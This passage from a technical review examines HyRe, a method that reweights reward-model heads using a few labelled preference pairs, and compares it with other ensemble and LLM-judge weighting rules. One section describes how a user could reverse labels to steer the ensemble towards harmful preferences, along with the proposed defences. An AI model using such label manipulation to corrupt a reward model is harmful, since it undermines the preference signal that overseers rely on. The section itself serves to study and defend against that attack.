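Shrinkage keeps the weights close to equal when labels are scarce and lets them move as labels accumulate. HyRe (hypothesis reweighting) does much the same with a simpler formula. It starts from equal weights and cuts a member's weight by the same factor each time that member ranks a labelled pair wrongly. Lee and colleagues published HyRe in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, two years after a preprint titled *Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*.

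### How HyRe works

The ensemble starts as one finished reward model. For each prompt and response, the model's last hidden layer computes a list of numbers, z. Lee and colleagues feed z to two small networks, each with a hidden layer of 128 units and 100 outputs. One of them learns during training. The other, called the prior network, keeps its random starting parameters for good. The score from head k is

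f_k = learned_k(z) + prior_k(z).

Training minimises the sum of the 100 heads' losses on UltraFeedback, a public set of preference pairs. The heads learn to rank those pairs in much the same way, but on unfamiliar prompts the learned part compensates less fully for the random part, so the heads differ. Labels from the target task can then show which heads suit it. Lee and colleagues also tried training the heads to disagree, but in early experiments this often produced varied but inaccurate heads.

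Once training is over, adapting the ensemble to a new task takes four steps:

1. Collect N labelled pairs from the task.
2. Score both responses in each pair with every head, and count the pairs that head k ranks wrongly. Call this number L_k.
3. Give head k the weight w_k = exp(−L_k) / [exp(−L₁) + … + exp(−L₁₀₀)].
4. Score any new response from the task as w₁f₁ + … + w₁₀₀f₁₀₀.

Each extra mistake multiplies a head's weight, relative to the others, by exp(−1), or about 0.37. The network doesn't change, and the ensemble can still score a single response without comparing it to another.

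On RewardBench, Lee and colleagues adapt the ensemble's weights to each subset separately, so "five labels" means five per subset. Someone using the method this way has to know which task a new prompt belongs to.

### The running example

A, B and C make one, two and three mistakes on the five pairs.

| Member | Mistakes | exp(−mistakes) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.368 | 0.67 |
| B | 2 | 0.135 | 0.24 |
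| C | 3 | 0.050 | 0.09 |

The ensemble's margins on the five pairs are +0.38, +0.48, +0.19, +0.66 and −0.22, so it gets four right. Equal weights on the same raw margins get two right, and A alone gets four. The weights were set using these same five pairs, so this isn't a fair test.

With a single label, the result depends on which pair the builder labels. Labelling pair 1 lowers only C's weight, giving 0.42 each for A and B and 0.16 for C. The ensemble then gets pairs 1 to 4 right, including three not used to set the weights. Labelling pair 2 lowers only B's weight, so C has as much weight as A and the ensemble still gets only two pairs right. Pair 3 has the same effect as pair 1, and pairs 4 and 5 don't help.

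HyRe reduces C's influence because C is often wrong, but it ignores the size of C's margins. If those margins were ten times as large, C would still outvote A and B at a weight of 0.09, and the ensemble would be back to two pairs. Heads that share a network probably have similar scales, but a builder who applies the rule to separately trained reward models should rescale their margins first.

### The Bayesian reading

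Lee and colleagues present the formula as a generalised form of Bayesian updating. Ordinary Bayesian updating multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by the probability it gave to the observed data. A probability p can be written as exp(−loss), where the loss is −log p. Generalised updating keeps the exponential and allows other losses:

new weight ∝ old weight × exp(−loss).

HyRe treats the heads as hypotheses, starts them all at 1/100 and uses the number of mistakes as the loss.

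The justification comes from Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*. They require an update to be coherent, which means that updating on one batch of data and then on another must give the same result as updating on both at once. The exponential rule has this property because exp(−a) × exp(−b) = exp(−(a + b)). They also show that the rule solves a minimisation problem. With K heads and equal starting weights, the problem is to minimise

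(w₁L₁ + … + w_K·L_K) + [w₁·log(K·w₁) + … + w_K·log(K·w_K)].

The part in round brackets is the weighted average of the heads' mistakes. The part in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from equal weights, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, and it penalises moving the weights away from 1/K. Bissiri and colleagues prove that coherence requires this particular penalty.

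The order in which the labels arrive therefore makes no difference. If the labels are random draws from the target task, the weight concentrates on the head with the lowest error rate as the number of labels grows.

The argument does not determine the scale of the loss. Counting each mistake as 2 or as 0.5 would satisfy coherence equally well but give quite different weights. Bissiri and colleagues discuss ways to choose the scale, such as matching the expected size of the two parts of the formula, but don't recommend one over the others. Lee and colleagues call the update the only rational one, which can be true only once the scale is fixed.

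A head's weight is also not necessarily the probability that the head is the right one. McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, distinguish a belief about which hypothesis is true from a decision about how to spread weight over the options. A loss-based update yields a belief only if the loss is a negative log-likelihood, up to scale and terms that don't depend on the hypothesis. One test is to add up exp(−loss) over all possible observations and check that the total is the same for every hypothesis.

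HyRe passes this test on preference pairs. A label can agree or disagree with a head, so the total is 1 + exp(−1), or 1.37, for every head. The rule is therefore Bayesian updating under the assumption that one of the heads is correct and each label independently contradicts it with probability 0.37/1.37, or 27%. This is hard to believe of a real ensemble, because no head is likely to be exactly right and a difficult pair tends to mislead many heads together. If the best head were wrong on only 10% of pairs, the matching update would divide a head's weight by 9 for each mistake, whereas HyRe divides it by 2.7. The Bayesian reading supports the form of the rule, but experiments are needed to show that its scale is about right.

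### Scoring each head alone

The convex optimisation in the previous section minimises the loss of the combined margin. HyRe instead minimises the weighted average of the heads' own losses, plus a penalty for moving away from equal weights. The average is linear in the weights, so without the penalty one head would get all the weight. HyRe gives a head no extra weight for being right where the others are wrong.

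In the running example, B is the only member that gets pair 5 right, and C gets every pair wrong that A does. With a weight of 0.45 on B, the ensemble would get all five pairs right, but HyRe gives B 0.24 because it takes into account only B's two mistakes.

Hauptvogel and Igel make the same objection to Bayesian weighting of neural networks, and propose weights based on the tandem loss, which is how often two members are wrong on the same input. It is zero for A and B and for B and C, and one labelled pair in five for A and C. Choosing weights to minimise the average tandem loss gives A two thirds, B one third and C nothing. In their experiments, a bound based on each member's own errors put all the weight on one network, while the tandem version spread it over several. But the tandem version improved clearly on equal weights only when the ensemble included weak networks saved partway through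 training. They also used half of each test set to fit the weights. A network with 100 heads has 4,950 pairs of heads, and forty labels are too few to measure how often each pair errs together.

HyRe needs only one count per head, and the scale of the loss limits how far those counts can move the weights. With 40 labels each, HyRe did better than GEM, the convex method, on the same heads.

The advantage should shrink as labels accumulate. If one head is right on 90% of pairs and another on 80%, the weaker head makes four more mistakes on average over 40 labels, and a gap of four gives the better head about 55 times the weight. After 200 labels the average gap is 20 mistakes, and the weaker head has practically no weight, even if it is right exactly where the better head is wrong. Lee and colleagues report results for at most 40 labels on reward models. With more labels, a builder could raise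 the temperature discussed below, or switch to a joint fit that can take into account that the heads make mistakes on different pairs.

HyRe's weights are also the same for every prompt in a task. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, let the weights vary by input for models that score partly finished solutions. They train a second network to predict which members are reliable on each input, with exponential weights as its target. They then shift weight towards members that give lower scores, because such models' scores tend to be too high. They report more accurate scores on reasoning problems with images. The second network needs its own validation set, so the method doesn't suit a handful of labels.

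### Counting mistakes or measuring confidence

HyRe could use the Bradley–Terry loss, also called cross-entropy, instead of counting mistakes. Lee and colleagues compared the two on three safety sets from RewardBench. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test set | No labels | Cross-entropy, 1 label | Cross-entropy, 10 labels | Mistakes, 1 label | Mistakes, 10 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
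| Do Not Answer | 58.6 | 62.5 | 62.3 | 60.8 | 71.3 |
| Harmless requests that sound harmful | 82.8 | 85.8 | 87.5 | 85.8 | 90.3 |
| Refusals | 88.9 | 92.5 | 93.2 | 90.0 | 95.2 |

With one label, cross-entropy does as well as counting mistakes or better, since it also uses the size of the margins. More labels improve it little, and on Do Not Answer not at all. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the loss having no upper limit. A head that ranks a pair wrongly by a margin of 10 has a loss of about 10, which divides its weight by 22,000, so one unlucky pair can eliminate a good head. Counting mistakes divides the weight by at most 2.7 per pair.

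The result is convincing for cross-entropy at its natural scale, but the comparison doesn't include a version with the loss divided by a constant, which would make the updates gentler. In the running example, cross-entropy cuts C's weight to 0.003 because C's mistakes are confident, and the ensemble still gets the same four pairs right.

### Temperature

The Bayesian argument leaves the scale open, and a temperature τ sets it through w_k ∝ exp(−L_k/τ). The standard rule uses τ = 1. Lee and colleagues varied τ and averaged the accuracy over subsets of RewardBench.

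| Temperature | 1 label | 5 labels | 20 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 92.9% | 93.1% | 92.9% |
| 0.5 | 92.8% | 93.1% | 93.5% |
| 1 | 92.7% | 93.1% | 93.7% |
| 10 | 92.4% | 92.6% | 92.9% |

A temperature of 0.01 puts all the weight on the heads with the fewest mistakes, and extra labels then bring no improvement. Small samples often rank heads in the wrong order. If two heads are right on 90% and 80% of pairs and err independently, the better one makes fewer mistakes on five pairs only 49% of the time. They tie 34% of the time, and the worse one makes fewer mistakes 17% of the time. A higher temperature keeps some weight on heads that were unlucky, but at 10 the weights barely move.

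Values between 0.5 and 2 work about equally well, with all the figures within 1.4 points of one another. A builder with twenty labels can therefore use the default and keep all the labels for setting the weights.

### How many heads, and how many matter

Lee and colleagues also drew smaller sets of heads at random from the 100.

| Heads | Equal weights | HyRe with 20 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 89.9% | 90.9% |
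| 10 | 91.1% | 92.1% |
| 25 | 92.2% | 93.0% |
| 50 | 92.3% | 93.4% |
| 100 | 92.4% | 93.7% |

Twenty labelled pairs add 0.8 to 1.3 points at every ensemble size, while going from 5 heads to 25 adds 2.3 points without any labels. Heads cost almost nothing, so a builder should have at least 50 before paying for annotation.

Lee and colleagues measure how many heads still influence the score after the update by calculating the effective number of heads, the exponential of the entropy of the weights. With 100 heads, it is 100 if all the weights are equal and 1 if one head has all the weight. In the running example it is 2.3 out of 3. After 20 labels it averages 43 out of 100 on RewardBench. It is highest on code, at 61 to 76, where the heads largely agree, and lowest on chat questions written to fool judges, at 22 to 28. The subsets with the fewest effective heads gained the most from the labels.

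Some heads are very inaccurate. The gap between the best and worst head's accuracy averages 73 percentage points across the subsets. It reaches 100 points on requests for offensive content, where one head ranks every pair correctly and another ranks every pair wrongly. HyRe's gains over equal weights may therefore come partly from removing bad heads, as ENCORE's seemed to, and partly from finding heads that fit the task. The ablations don't separate these two effects.

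### Choosing which pairs to label

If the builder has many unlabelled pairs, the current weights can help decide which one to label next. Lee and colleagues tried two criteria. The first picks the pair on which the weighted ensemble is least certain. The second, BALD, subtracts the heads' average uncertainty from the ensemble's uncertainty, so it favours pairs on which individual heads are confident but disagree.

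| Labels | Random pairs | Least certain | BALD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.4% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| 1 | 85.3% | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 5 | 87.0% | 86.7% | 87.1% |
| 20 | 88.0% | 88.6% | 88.6% |
| 40 | 88.8% | 89.8% | 89.0% |

These runs start from a lower accuracy than the temperature and ensemble-size tests, so only the differences within the table are comparable. Actively choosing which pairs to label is about a point worse than choosing them at random with one label, and at most a point better with 40. It also requires an annotator to label the pairs one at a time, with the weights updated between labels. Random pairs are good enough for most purposes, and the convergence guarantee assumes them.

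### Fine-tuning and prompting with the same labels

A builder could instead use the same labels for fine-tuning, which changes the network's parameters. Lee and colleagues compared the two on Camelyon17, a tissue-slide image-classification task, using 4, 8, 16 and 32 labelled images. HyRe was better with 4 and 8, and fine-tuning overtook it as the number of labels increased. With few labels, choosing among ready-made heads is probably less error-prone than adjusting a whole network.

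Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Each model improved on the kind of preference it was trained for and got significantly worse on the other. HyRe improved on its target and kept or slightly raised its accuracy on the other. Fine-tuning used the full training sets, so the two methods didn't have equal numbers of labels, and Lee and colleagues offer the comparison only as a point of reference. It still shows an advantage of separate weights, since the builder can store one set per task and switch between them, while a fine-tuned model has lost some of its earlier ability.

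Labelled pairs can also go into the prompt of an LLM judge as examples. The table gives accuracy in percent on two RewardBench sets.

| Method | Do Not Answer: 0 labels | 5 | 10 | Refusals: 0 labels | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, examples in prompt | 44.4 | 60.2 | 64.7 | 79.4 | 80.5 | 82.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, examples in prompt | 46.6 | 59.6 | 63.4 | 61.6 | 80.0 | 72.2 |
| HyRe | 58.6 | 69.1 | 71.3 | 88.9 | 94.0 | 95.2 |

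HyRe is ahead at every number of labels, but it also starts well ahead because it builds on a specialised reward model. On Do Not Answer, ten examples raise GPT-4o-mini by 20 points and HyRe by 13, so the judge gains more from the same labels. Longer prompts are less reliable. With 20 examples, Llama's accuracy falls to 41.2% on Do Not Answer and 44.4% on Refusals. Both judges are small models from 2024, and the gains from Yue and colleagues' written guidance suggest that a current judge could use the same labels better.

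### Tasks where reweighting gains nothing

HyRe raised accuracy on Camelyon17 from 71.5% to 75.2%, though with standard deviations of 3.4 and 5.3 points. It made almost no difference on four other datasets from the same benchmark collection, WILDS. Equal weights and HyRe both scored 58.1 on online comments, 54.2 on product reviews and 32.8 on satellite images, and they scored 30.9 and 31.0 respectively on photographs from wildlife cameras. Lee and colleagues suspect that these shifts are structural. A new camera location, for example, changes what the images look like, and none of the heads handles the change correctly. The heads extend the training data in different ways, and no weighting of them can produce the right behaviour if none of them extends the data correctly, or if they all agree.

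HyRe's non-negative weights are a sensible precaution when labels are few, but they prevent it from inverting the scores of a head that is usually wrong. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino allow negative weights in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, and use a small calibration set to learn whether to trust, ignore or invert a reward model.

### Adapting to individual people

Lee and colleagues see personalisation as the method's best use, because people's tastes conflict and a varied ensemble can represent several of them. In a test with five personas, they report an average accuracy gain of 20% over the best earlier reward model of the same size. Much of their personalisation data is synthetic, including preferences that a language model produced for invented people and explanations scored for readers at five levels of schooling.

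Other methods learn the heads from data that record which user gave which label. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) trains shared heads together with weights for each known user. For a new user, it keeps the heads fixed and fits non-negative weights to a few pairs by minimising the Bradley–Terry loss, which is the convex program from the previous section. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) fits a new user's weights by logistic regression on a few dozen pairs.

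Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, tested personal weights on Community Alignment, a dataset that records individual people's choices. They fitted shared weights and personal adjustments on 140 users, then learned new adjustments for 60 others from 5, 10, 25 or 50 pairs each. The adjustments never beat the shared weights alone, and with five pairs they lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. The shared weights alone beat the original reward model by 2.9 points on new users.

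Eldagla and colleagues checked that their method can find personal preferences when they exist. For invented users designed to have conflicting tastes, a user's own weights scored 40 points higher than another user's. On the real data, the difference was about zero. They also report, citing private correspondence with LoRe's developers, that a preprocessing bug affected LoRe's published accuracies. In their corrected comparison, LoRe scored below the original reward model.

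The experiment did not include HyRe, whose heads come from random priors and which updates more cautiously than a fit of the Bradley–Terry loss. It is still relevant to when a few labels are worth collecting. A benchmark subset such as Do Not Answer has one consistent standard that differs from the average of the training data, and a few labels reveal it. An individual's choices may differ from that average mostly by noise, or in ways that the available heads don't represent, in which case five labels mainly add error.

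### Unrepresentative and misleading labels

The labelled pairs may come from the wrong mixture of tasks. Lee and colleagues combined pairs from a mathematics subset with pairs from a subset of harmless requests that sound harmful, then tested the resulting weights on each subset.

| Share of labels from mathematics | Accuracy on mathematics | Accuracy on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.6% | 88.3% |
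| 10% | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| 50% | 98.5% | 87.2% |
| 90% | 99.5% | 85.9% |
| 100% | 99.7% | 84.2% |

When only 10% of the labels come from mathematics, the ensemble keeps 97% of the gain on mathematics that it gets from mathematics labels alone, which Lee and colleagues take as a sign of robustness. The result is weaker for harmless requests, where the ensemble keeps about 40% of the corresponding gain with 10% of the labels. Heads that are good at mathematics are evidently easy to identify, while a subtler preference requires a larger share of the labels.

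Lee and colleagues warn that a user who supplies the labels could choose them to steer the ensemble towards harmful preferences. Reversing one label can change the weight ratio between two heads by a factor of exp(2), or 7.4, and reversing two can change it by a factor of 55. At least one of the 100 heads prefers the wrong response on every pair about offensive requests, so an attacker could steer the ensemble towards such a head. Lee and colleagues suggest filtering the adaptation pairs against known harmful content, restricting the kinds of feedback users can give, and keeping a log. The log is easy to audit because the labelled pairs completely determine the weights.

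## The rules compared on the same models

Lee and colleagues ran HyRe and most of the other rules on one ensemble of reward-model heads and measured each rule's accuracy on RewardBench. The label counts in the table give the number of labelled pairs for each target task.

| Rule | Labels per task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | none | 59.03% |
| Confidence weighting | none | 68.32% |
| Entropy weighting | none | 68.38% |
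| Average of margins | none | 83.44% |
| Average of probabilities | none | 83.65% |
| Majority vote | none | 83.71% |
| HyRe | 1 | 83.88% |
| HyRe | 5 | 85.73% |
| HyRe | 10 | 86.26% |
| HyRe | 20 | 87.11% |
| HyRe | 40 | 87.74% |
| GEM (convex fit) | 40 | 84.49% |
| GEM with oracle weights | the test answers | 89.51% |

The three rules that treat all heads equally score within 0.3 points of one another, and HyRe with one label scores about the same. HyRe is 2.0 points ahead of the majority vote with five labels and 4.0 points ahead with 40. Lee and colleagues give no error bars for this comparison and don't state which RewardBench subsets it covers or which entropy formula they used. In their test of ensemble size, the 95% intervals for 100 heads were about ±0.14 points. If the results here vary by a similar amount, HyRe's lead is reliable with five or more labels but not with one.

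The claim that HyRe beats GEM at the same number of labels is tested directly only at 40 labels, where HyRe leads by 3.3 points. The claim probably holds for 5, 10 and 20 labels too, because HyRe with five labels beats GEM with 40, and GEM is unlikely to improve with fewer. Above 40 labels, a convex fit could overtake HyRe, because GEM's oracle weights score higher than HyRe does at any label count in the table. The comparison includes no fit that shrinks the weights towards equality.

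### The weak single model

The equal-weight average scores 24 points higher than the single model, but a builder who already has a finished reward model would not see a gain close to that size. Lee and colleagues also attached 100 heads to each of three finished models and report the following accuracies on RewardBench.

| Finished reward model | On its own | 100 heads, equal weights | HyRe, 1 label | HyRe, 5 labels | HyRe, 10 labels |
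|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2B | 84.5% | 84.5% | 85.3% | 86.4% | 87.2% |
| GRM-Gemma2-2B | 88.4% | 87.1% | 86.5% | 88.5% | 89.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 94.0% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 94.7% | 95.0% |

Equal weighting never beats the model that the heads came from, and on GRM-Gemma2-2B the fitted weights need five labels to match that model. The gain over equal weights is steadier as a share of errors removed than in raw numbers. Fitting on ten labels removes 17%, 20% and 17% of the equal-weight ensemble's errors on the three models, and 17% in the comparison of rules above. On the two Gemma models, about half or more of the gain comes from the Safety section, where accuracy rises by 6.3 and 5.0 points. Accuracy on Chat Hard, which has many pairs written to fool judges, changes by −0.4 and +1.6 points and stays below the original model's on both.

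The 59.03% must therefore come from something much weaker than a finished reward model, presumably a single head with its random component. This would also explain why entropy weighting did poorly, since averaging 100 heads cancels most of their random components, while a rule that relies on a few heads keeps them. Lee and colleagues don't offer this explanation.

A rough calculation supports this. Suppose every pair has the same true margin and the heads' errors are normally distributed and equally correlated. Under these assumptions, accuracies of 59.03% for one head and 83.44% for the average of 100 imply an error correlation of about 0.05, and an equal average of five heads would be right on 68% of pairs. Entropy and confidence weighting both scored 68%, which is consistent with their weights being concentrated on a few heads.

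Jiménez's confidence formula, which Lee and colleagues cite, shouldn't cause such a collapse, because its weights differ by at most a factor of two. Averaging raw margins gives very confident heads far more influence than that and still scored 83.44%. Lee and colleagues' code may have used a much steeper formula, or one that favours unsure heads, as the formula in Yunis's thesis does. In either case, the result is good evidence against concentrating the weight on a few random heads, but weak evidence against gentler rules such as ENCORE's.

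The heads in this comparison may also be unusually poor. In another test, the heads disagreed with their ensemble on an average of 18.9% of pairs, so on average they could be at most 18.9 points less accurate than the ensemble. But the single model here is 24.4 points less accurate than the equal-weight average. In the test of ensemble size, using five random heads instead of all 100 lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points, compared with the 15 implied here.

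### Two separately trained models

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BaseReward*, compared rules for combining the scores of two complete reward models that accept images and text. They built one on the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B and one on InternVL3-8B, and trained both on the same seven preference datasets. The rules were equal weights, weights proportional to each model's accuracy on 1,000 labelled pairs, and weights proportional to each model's average margin on those pairs, which they call confidence.

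The table gives accuracy in percent. The multimodal column averages three benchmarks whose prompts include images. RM-Bench is a text benchmark that tests, among other things, whether a model still prefers the response with better content when the other response has a more attractive style.

| | Multimodal | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Average of the two text benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL alone | 81.0 | 80.9 | 68.7 | 74.8 |
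| InternVL3 alone | 78.1 | 86.0 | 76.2 | 81.1 |
| Equal weights | 82.6 | 85.8 | 75.7 | 80.7 |
| Accuracy weights | 81.2 | 82.3 | 72.9 | 77.6 |
| Confidence weights | 80.4 | 82.3 | 73.0 | 77.7 |
| Equal weights, with a third, text-only model | 82.6 | 88.3 | 77.1 | 82.7 |

Equal weights beat both kinds of labelled weights on all five benchmarks. They also beat the better single model on multimodal benchmarks, 82.6 to 81.0, but score slightly lower on text, where InternVL3 alone gets 81.1 and averaging gets 80.7. Averaging doesn't require knowing which model is better for each kind of prompt.

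The labelled weights probably failed because Zhang and colleagues sampled the 1,000 labelled pairs from the training datasets. If they sampled uniformly, about 80% of the pairs were multimodal and about 70% came from one dataset, MMPR, which holds two million of the 2.8 million training pairs. Such a sample would favour Qwen2.5-VL, the better model on images, and the text score does fall towards Qwen2.5-VL's. If the two models had also trained on those pairs, their accuracies would partly measure memorisation.

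The size of the drop is harder to explain. Models with accuracies of 90% and 80% would get weights of 0.53 and 0.47, and such a small difference shouldn't lower the text result by three points. The weights may have been more uneven than the description implies. The problem with weighting by average margin is that it counts a model's scale twice. Doubling a model's scores doubles both its margins and its weight before normalisation, so its influence quadruples.

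Adding a third model, built on Qwen3-8B and trained only on the text data, raised the text average by 2.0 points, more than any weighting did. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to the ensemble's greater diversity. But their earlier experiments show that text-only language models beat vision-language models on text benchmarks after training on the same text data, so the third model may simply have been the strongest of the three on text.

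### Why both results can be right

Using labels to combine the scores gained four points with Lee and colleagues' 100 heads but lost one to three points with Zhang and colleagues' two models. The labels for HyRe, Lee and colleagues' method, came from the subset on which the ensemble would be tested, so they measured the heads' accuracy on that task. Zhang and colleagues' labels measured accuracy on the training mixture.

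HyRe also sets new weights for each subset, whereas Zhang and colleagues used one pair of weights for everything. Qwen2.5-VL scores 2.9 points higher than InternVL3 on the multimodal benchmarks and 6.3 points lower on text, so fixed weights that favour either model hurt results on one kind of prompt.

There is also much less to gain from weighting two models than from weighting 100 heads. The heads differ so widely in accuracy on each subset that labels can be used to find some very good and some very bad ones, while two models have only one free weight. If Zhang and colleagues had applied HyRe to the text benchmarks with 40 labels, InternVL3 would have made about 2.5 fewer mistakes than Qwen2.5-VL on average, which would have given it about 12 times the weight. The ensemble would then have behaved almost like InternVL3 alone and scored around 81.1, compared with 80.7 for the plain average.

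HyRe needs few labels per task, but a builder with many tasks still has to collect a lot of them. Lee and colleagues list 21 RewardBench subsets in one of their tests, and 40 labels for each would total 840, close to the 1,000 that Zhang and colleagues used.

### Panels of LLM judges

Comparisons on panels of LLM judges mostly find that the best judge is as good as the whole panel. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine judges from seven model families compared 1,000 pairs from RewardBench. Majority voting, voting weighted by each judge's accuracy, and the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's error rates from agreement alone, were each right on 92.7% of pairs. The best single judge was right on 95.5%.

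The paper attributes the three-way tie to shared mistakes, but the accuracy weights tie for a simpler reason. Four judges can overrule five only if their combined weight is larger. With weights equal to accuracy and a best judge at 95.5%, four judges have a combined weight of at most 3.82. If every judge is right on at least 77% of pairs, any five have a combined weight of at least 3.85, so the weighted vote always matches the majority vote. The tie is therefore weak evidence about steeper weights, such as the log-odds weights that gained more than three points in Yanran Li's comparison.

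*Nine Judges* also tried weights that account for correlations between judges, similar to the covariance weights used for forecasts. On RewardBench, these closed about a fifth (1.4 points) of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges, but they did worse than the majority vote on a dataset of commonsense inferences. The paper calls them unstable and leaves them out of its main results.

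*SLMJury* (2026) tested all ten possible panels of three from its five most accurate small judges on grading answers to closed-ended questions. The panels' majority votes were right in 88.82% to 89.61% of cases, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. When judges debated instead of voting, every combination did worse than its strongest member, by 0.7 to 3.3 points.

Weights that change from one response to the next did better in a study with plenty of labels. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) combined six judges with 7 to 12 billion parameters each. Each judge gives a probability for each possible rating. The ensemble raises each judge's probabilities to a power set by its weight, then multiplies them together. A small network trained on labelled examples chooses the weights for each response. The table gives the rank correlation with human scores, averaged over ten combinations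 of dataset and rating scale.

| Rule | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.304 |
| Fixed weights from the judges' error covariance | 0.341 |
| Best single judge for each combination | 0.341 |
| Weights chosen for each response | 0.383 |

Only the lead over equal weights is statistically significant. The interval for the lead over fixed covariance weights includes zero, running from −0.001 to 0.085. Liu and colleagues then ran the same configuration on six further combinations. They report an average lead over equal weights of 0.060 across all 16, so the average on the six new ones was only about 0.029, compared with 0.079 on the original ten. The lower figure is still a gain, and it is a better guide to what a new user could expect.

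Lail and Markham tried something similar on RewardBench 2, with less success. They blended the scores of a small and a large GPT-5.4 judge, using the spread of the small judge's repeated ratings to decide how much weight to give the large one. The blend was right on 83.2% of the prompts used to tune it. On held-out prompts it was right on 80.2%, while averaging eight ratings by the large judge alone was right on 81.5%. The held-out set has only about 340 prompts, so the 1.3-point deficit could be chance, but the result gives no evidence that the blend is better. The spread of ratings was a poor signal of error. It is larger for a randomly chosen wrong judgment than for a randomly chosen correct one only about 60% of the time.

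*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) simulates six judges of uneven quality that err independently. Reliability weights learned without labels, by expectation maximisation, raised accuracy from 59.7% to 72.6% in one set-up and from 52.0% to 61.1% in another. These gains are far larger than any on real panels, where the judges share mistakes.

*AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) addresses small test sets. Dawid–Skene estimates a full table of errors for each judge, which takes more than a few hundred items. AGORA places all responses on one quality scale and describes each judge by a sensitivity and a set of rating thresholds. Ahn reports that AGORA matches or beats Dawid–Skene on large sets and that its advantage grows as the set shrinks. Ahn also reports that a measure of dispersion, which needs no labels, predicts when weighting will help.

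### Votes against averages

Lee and colleagues' heads share one network and one training run, and the choice between averaging and voting changed the result by 0.3 points. The choice matters more when the verdict format discards information. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), a single judge assessed responses against each criterion of a rubric, with all criteria weighted equally. The ensemble added up either the judge's pass-or-fail verdicts or its probabilities of a pass. The table gives the share of response pairs ranked correctly.

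| Judge and dataset | Pass or fail | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, PointRubric | 74.1% | 93.5% |
| Mistral-7B, RubricHub-6 | 73.8% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PointRubric | 91.0% | 96.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub-6 | 88.7% | 93.2% |

Using probabilities does better than counting passed criteria in every comparison, by 4.5 to 19.3 points. Counting gives the same total to any two responses that pass the same number of criteria, so ties probably explain much of the gap, as they did for Lail and Markham's whole-number ratings. All the probabilities come from one judge and share a scale, unlike the scores in *EvoLM*, where voting did better.

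### Which orderings hold across studies

The table compares equal weights with weights based on labels. For Lee and colleagues, the label-based weights are HyRe's with 40 labels per task. For Yanran Li they are log-odds weights, and for Liu and colleagues they are the fixed covariance weights. All the other comparisons use accuracy weights.

| Study and benchmark | Members | Equal weights | Labelled weights | Best member |
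|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, RewardBench | 100 heads | 83.4% | 87.7% | |
| Yanran Li, RewardBench | 104 judges | 90.2% | 93.6% | |
| Yanran Li, JudgeBench | 38 judges | 70.4% | 73.9% | |
| Liu and colleagues, rank correlation | 6 judges | 0.304 | 0.341 | 0.341 |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, RewardBench | 9 judges | 92.7% | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues, multimodal | 2 models | 82.6% | 81.2% | 81.0% |
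| Zhang and colleagues, text | 2 models | 80.7% | 77.6% | 81.1% |

Weights based on labels beat equal weights in the first four rows, where the labels came from the same task as the test and the formula allowed members' weights to differ widely. They don't help in the last three rows. *Nine Judges* used a formula that could hardly change the vote, and Zhang and colleagues used labels from a different mixture of tasks. The number of members may matter too, but no study in the table varies it while keeping the source of the labels the same.

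An equal-weight ensemble usually scores close to its best member and seldom beats it by more than a point or two. It scores well below the best member when the members' quality is uneven, as in the FLIP experiment of Wang and colleagues. But identifying the best member requires labels, so someone without labels can't just use that member instead.

Confidence and entropy weights did worse than equal weights on both sets of reward models, by 15 points in Lee and colleagues' comparison and by two to three points in Zhang and colleagues'. Such weights helped in ENCORE and URW, but both combined a single model's ratings on several criteria.

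The only evidence that HyRe outperforms a convex fit comes from Lee and colleagues, who compared the two at one label count and on heads designed to differ at random. None of these studies compares the two methods on separately trained reward models.

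## Oracle weights and how far a few labels go

In the comparison of rules, GEM scored about 6 points higher than equal weights when it fitted its weights on the test answers. A few labels can recover some of that gain, but part of it is luck that no number of labels can reproduce.

### Best heads and best weights

The best-head oracle is the accuracy of the single head that ranks the most test pairs correctly. The best-weight oracle is the highest accuracy that any non-negative weights summing to one reach on the test pairs. The best weights can't do worse than the best head, because they can put all the weight on that head. In the running example, the best head is A, which ranks four of five pairs correctly, while the best weights rank all five correctly. If C gets no weight, any weight for B between 1/3 and 0.6 achieves this, with the rest on A.

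GEM searches for the weights with the lowest loss, which need not be the most accurate, so its oracle score isn't a strict upper limit. *Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2026) computes the most accurate weights exactly, for language models that vote on the answer to a question. For each question, the weights under which the right answer wins form a region with flat sides. The best weights lie where the most regions overlap, and a mixed-integer linear program finds them using one yes-or-no variable per question. Ordinary solvers can handle about ten models and a thousand questions. All weights inside the overlap are equally accurate on those questions, so the method uses the ones furthest from the edges. In the running example, these are half on A and half on B, which makes the smallest of the five margins +0.10.

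### How much of the gap the labels close

The oracle gap is the score with the best weights minus the score with equal weights. The table shows this gap for the three finished reward models to which Lee and colleagues attached 100 heads. It also shows the share of the gap that HyRe closes at each number of labels per RewardBench subset.

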